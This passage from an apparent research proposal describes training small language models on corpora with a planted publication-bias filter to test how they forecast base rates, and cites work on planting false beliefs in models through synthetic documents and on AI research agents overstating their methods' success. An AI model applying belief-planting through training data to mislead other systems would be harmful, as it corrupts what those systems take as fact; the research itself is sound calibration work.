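This requires 120 small models. Unlike real corpora, the corpora for a given base rate differ only in the filter and its description, so any rise in the forecasts as ρ increases must come from the filter. If the average forecast in the 20% fields rose from 20% at ρ = 1 to 44% at ρ = 10, λ would be 0.5.

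A description might lower the model's forecasts regardless of the ratio it contains. Some corpora should contain a description with the wrong ratio to rule this out. The table shows what three kinds of model would forecast when the true base rate is 20% and the true ρ is 10.

| Model | Text states a ratio of 3 | Text states 10 | Text states 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the description | 71% | 71% | 71% |
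| Becomes generally more pessimistic | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Uses the stated ratio | 45% | 20% | 8% |

If the only stated ratio were 3, the last two models would be almost indistinguishable. Models would probably learn the description as a fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training on planted documents changed a large open model's beliefs, even though the model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written. The experiment would test whether a model then applies the fact when it forecasts.

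The same trial can test the corrections. A selection model would estimate ρ from the z-values in the filtered reports, without access to the planted value, and that estimate would be used to reweight the text or divide the odds. Some corpora should also violate the usual assumptions, for instance by omitting every failed pilot study. This would show how much error can remain after correcting with a single selection ratio when the filter treats some attempts differently from others.

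No published version of this experiment seems to exist, but others have used parts of the method. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on controlled corpora with planted false answers. On a measure that should be close to 100% after training on a clean corpus, a model with 86 million parameters reached 99.7%, while one with 3.5 million reached only 64.1%. The planted-filter experiment would use its unfiltered corpora to check whether a model is large enough. If a model can't learn a 20% base rate from text in which 20% of attempts succeed, its errors on filtered text are weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

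*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) uses small models to compare methods of removing social biases with little compute. It first checks that its small corpus contains the kinds of imbalance found in the text used to train BERT, an older and larger model. A planted filter would need a similar check against real abstracts, such as whether null results in the filtered text are as brief and as rarely mentioned again as they are in journals.

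*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) puts a known answer in the data that models analyse, not in their training text. AI agents searched simulated financial data for a way to forecast returns, then stated the probability that their method would beat a simple benchmark. When they concluded that they had found a way, four models gave average probabilities of 54% to 69%, but their methods beat the benchmark only 8% to 48% of the time. The record includes every run, so missing failures can't explain the gap. But all four models had learned from ordinary text, so the experiment can't show how much of their optimism came from that text.

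Small models may also be too weak to use a description of the filter, even if larger ones could. Researchers could repeat the experiment by further training a large open model on the invented fields. Its earlier training would include real discussions of publication bias, so they would also need to train a control version on the same reports with no filter applied.
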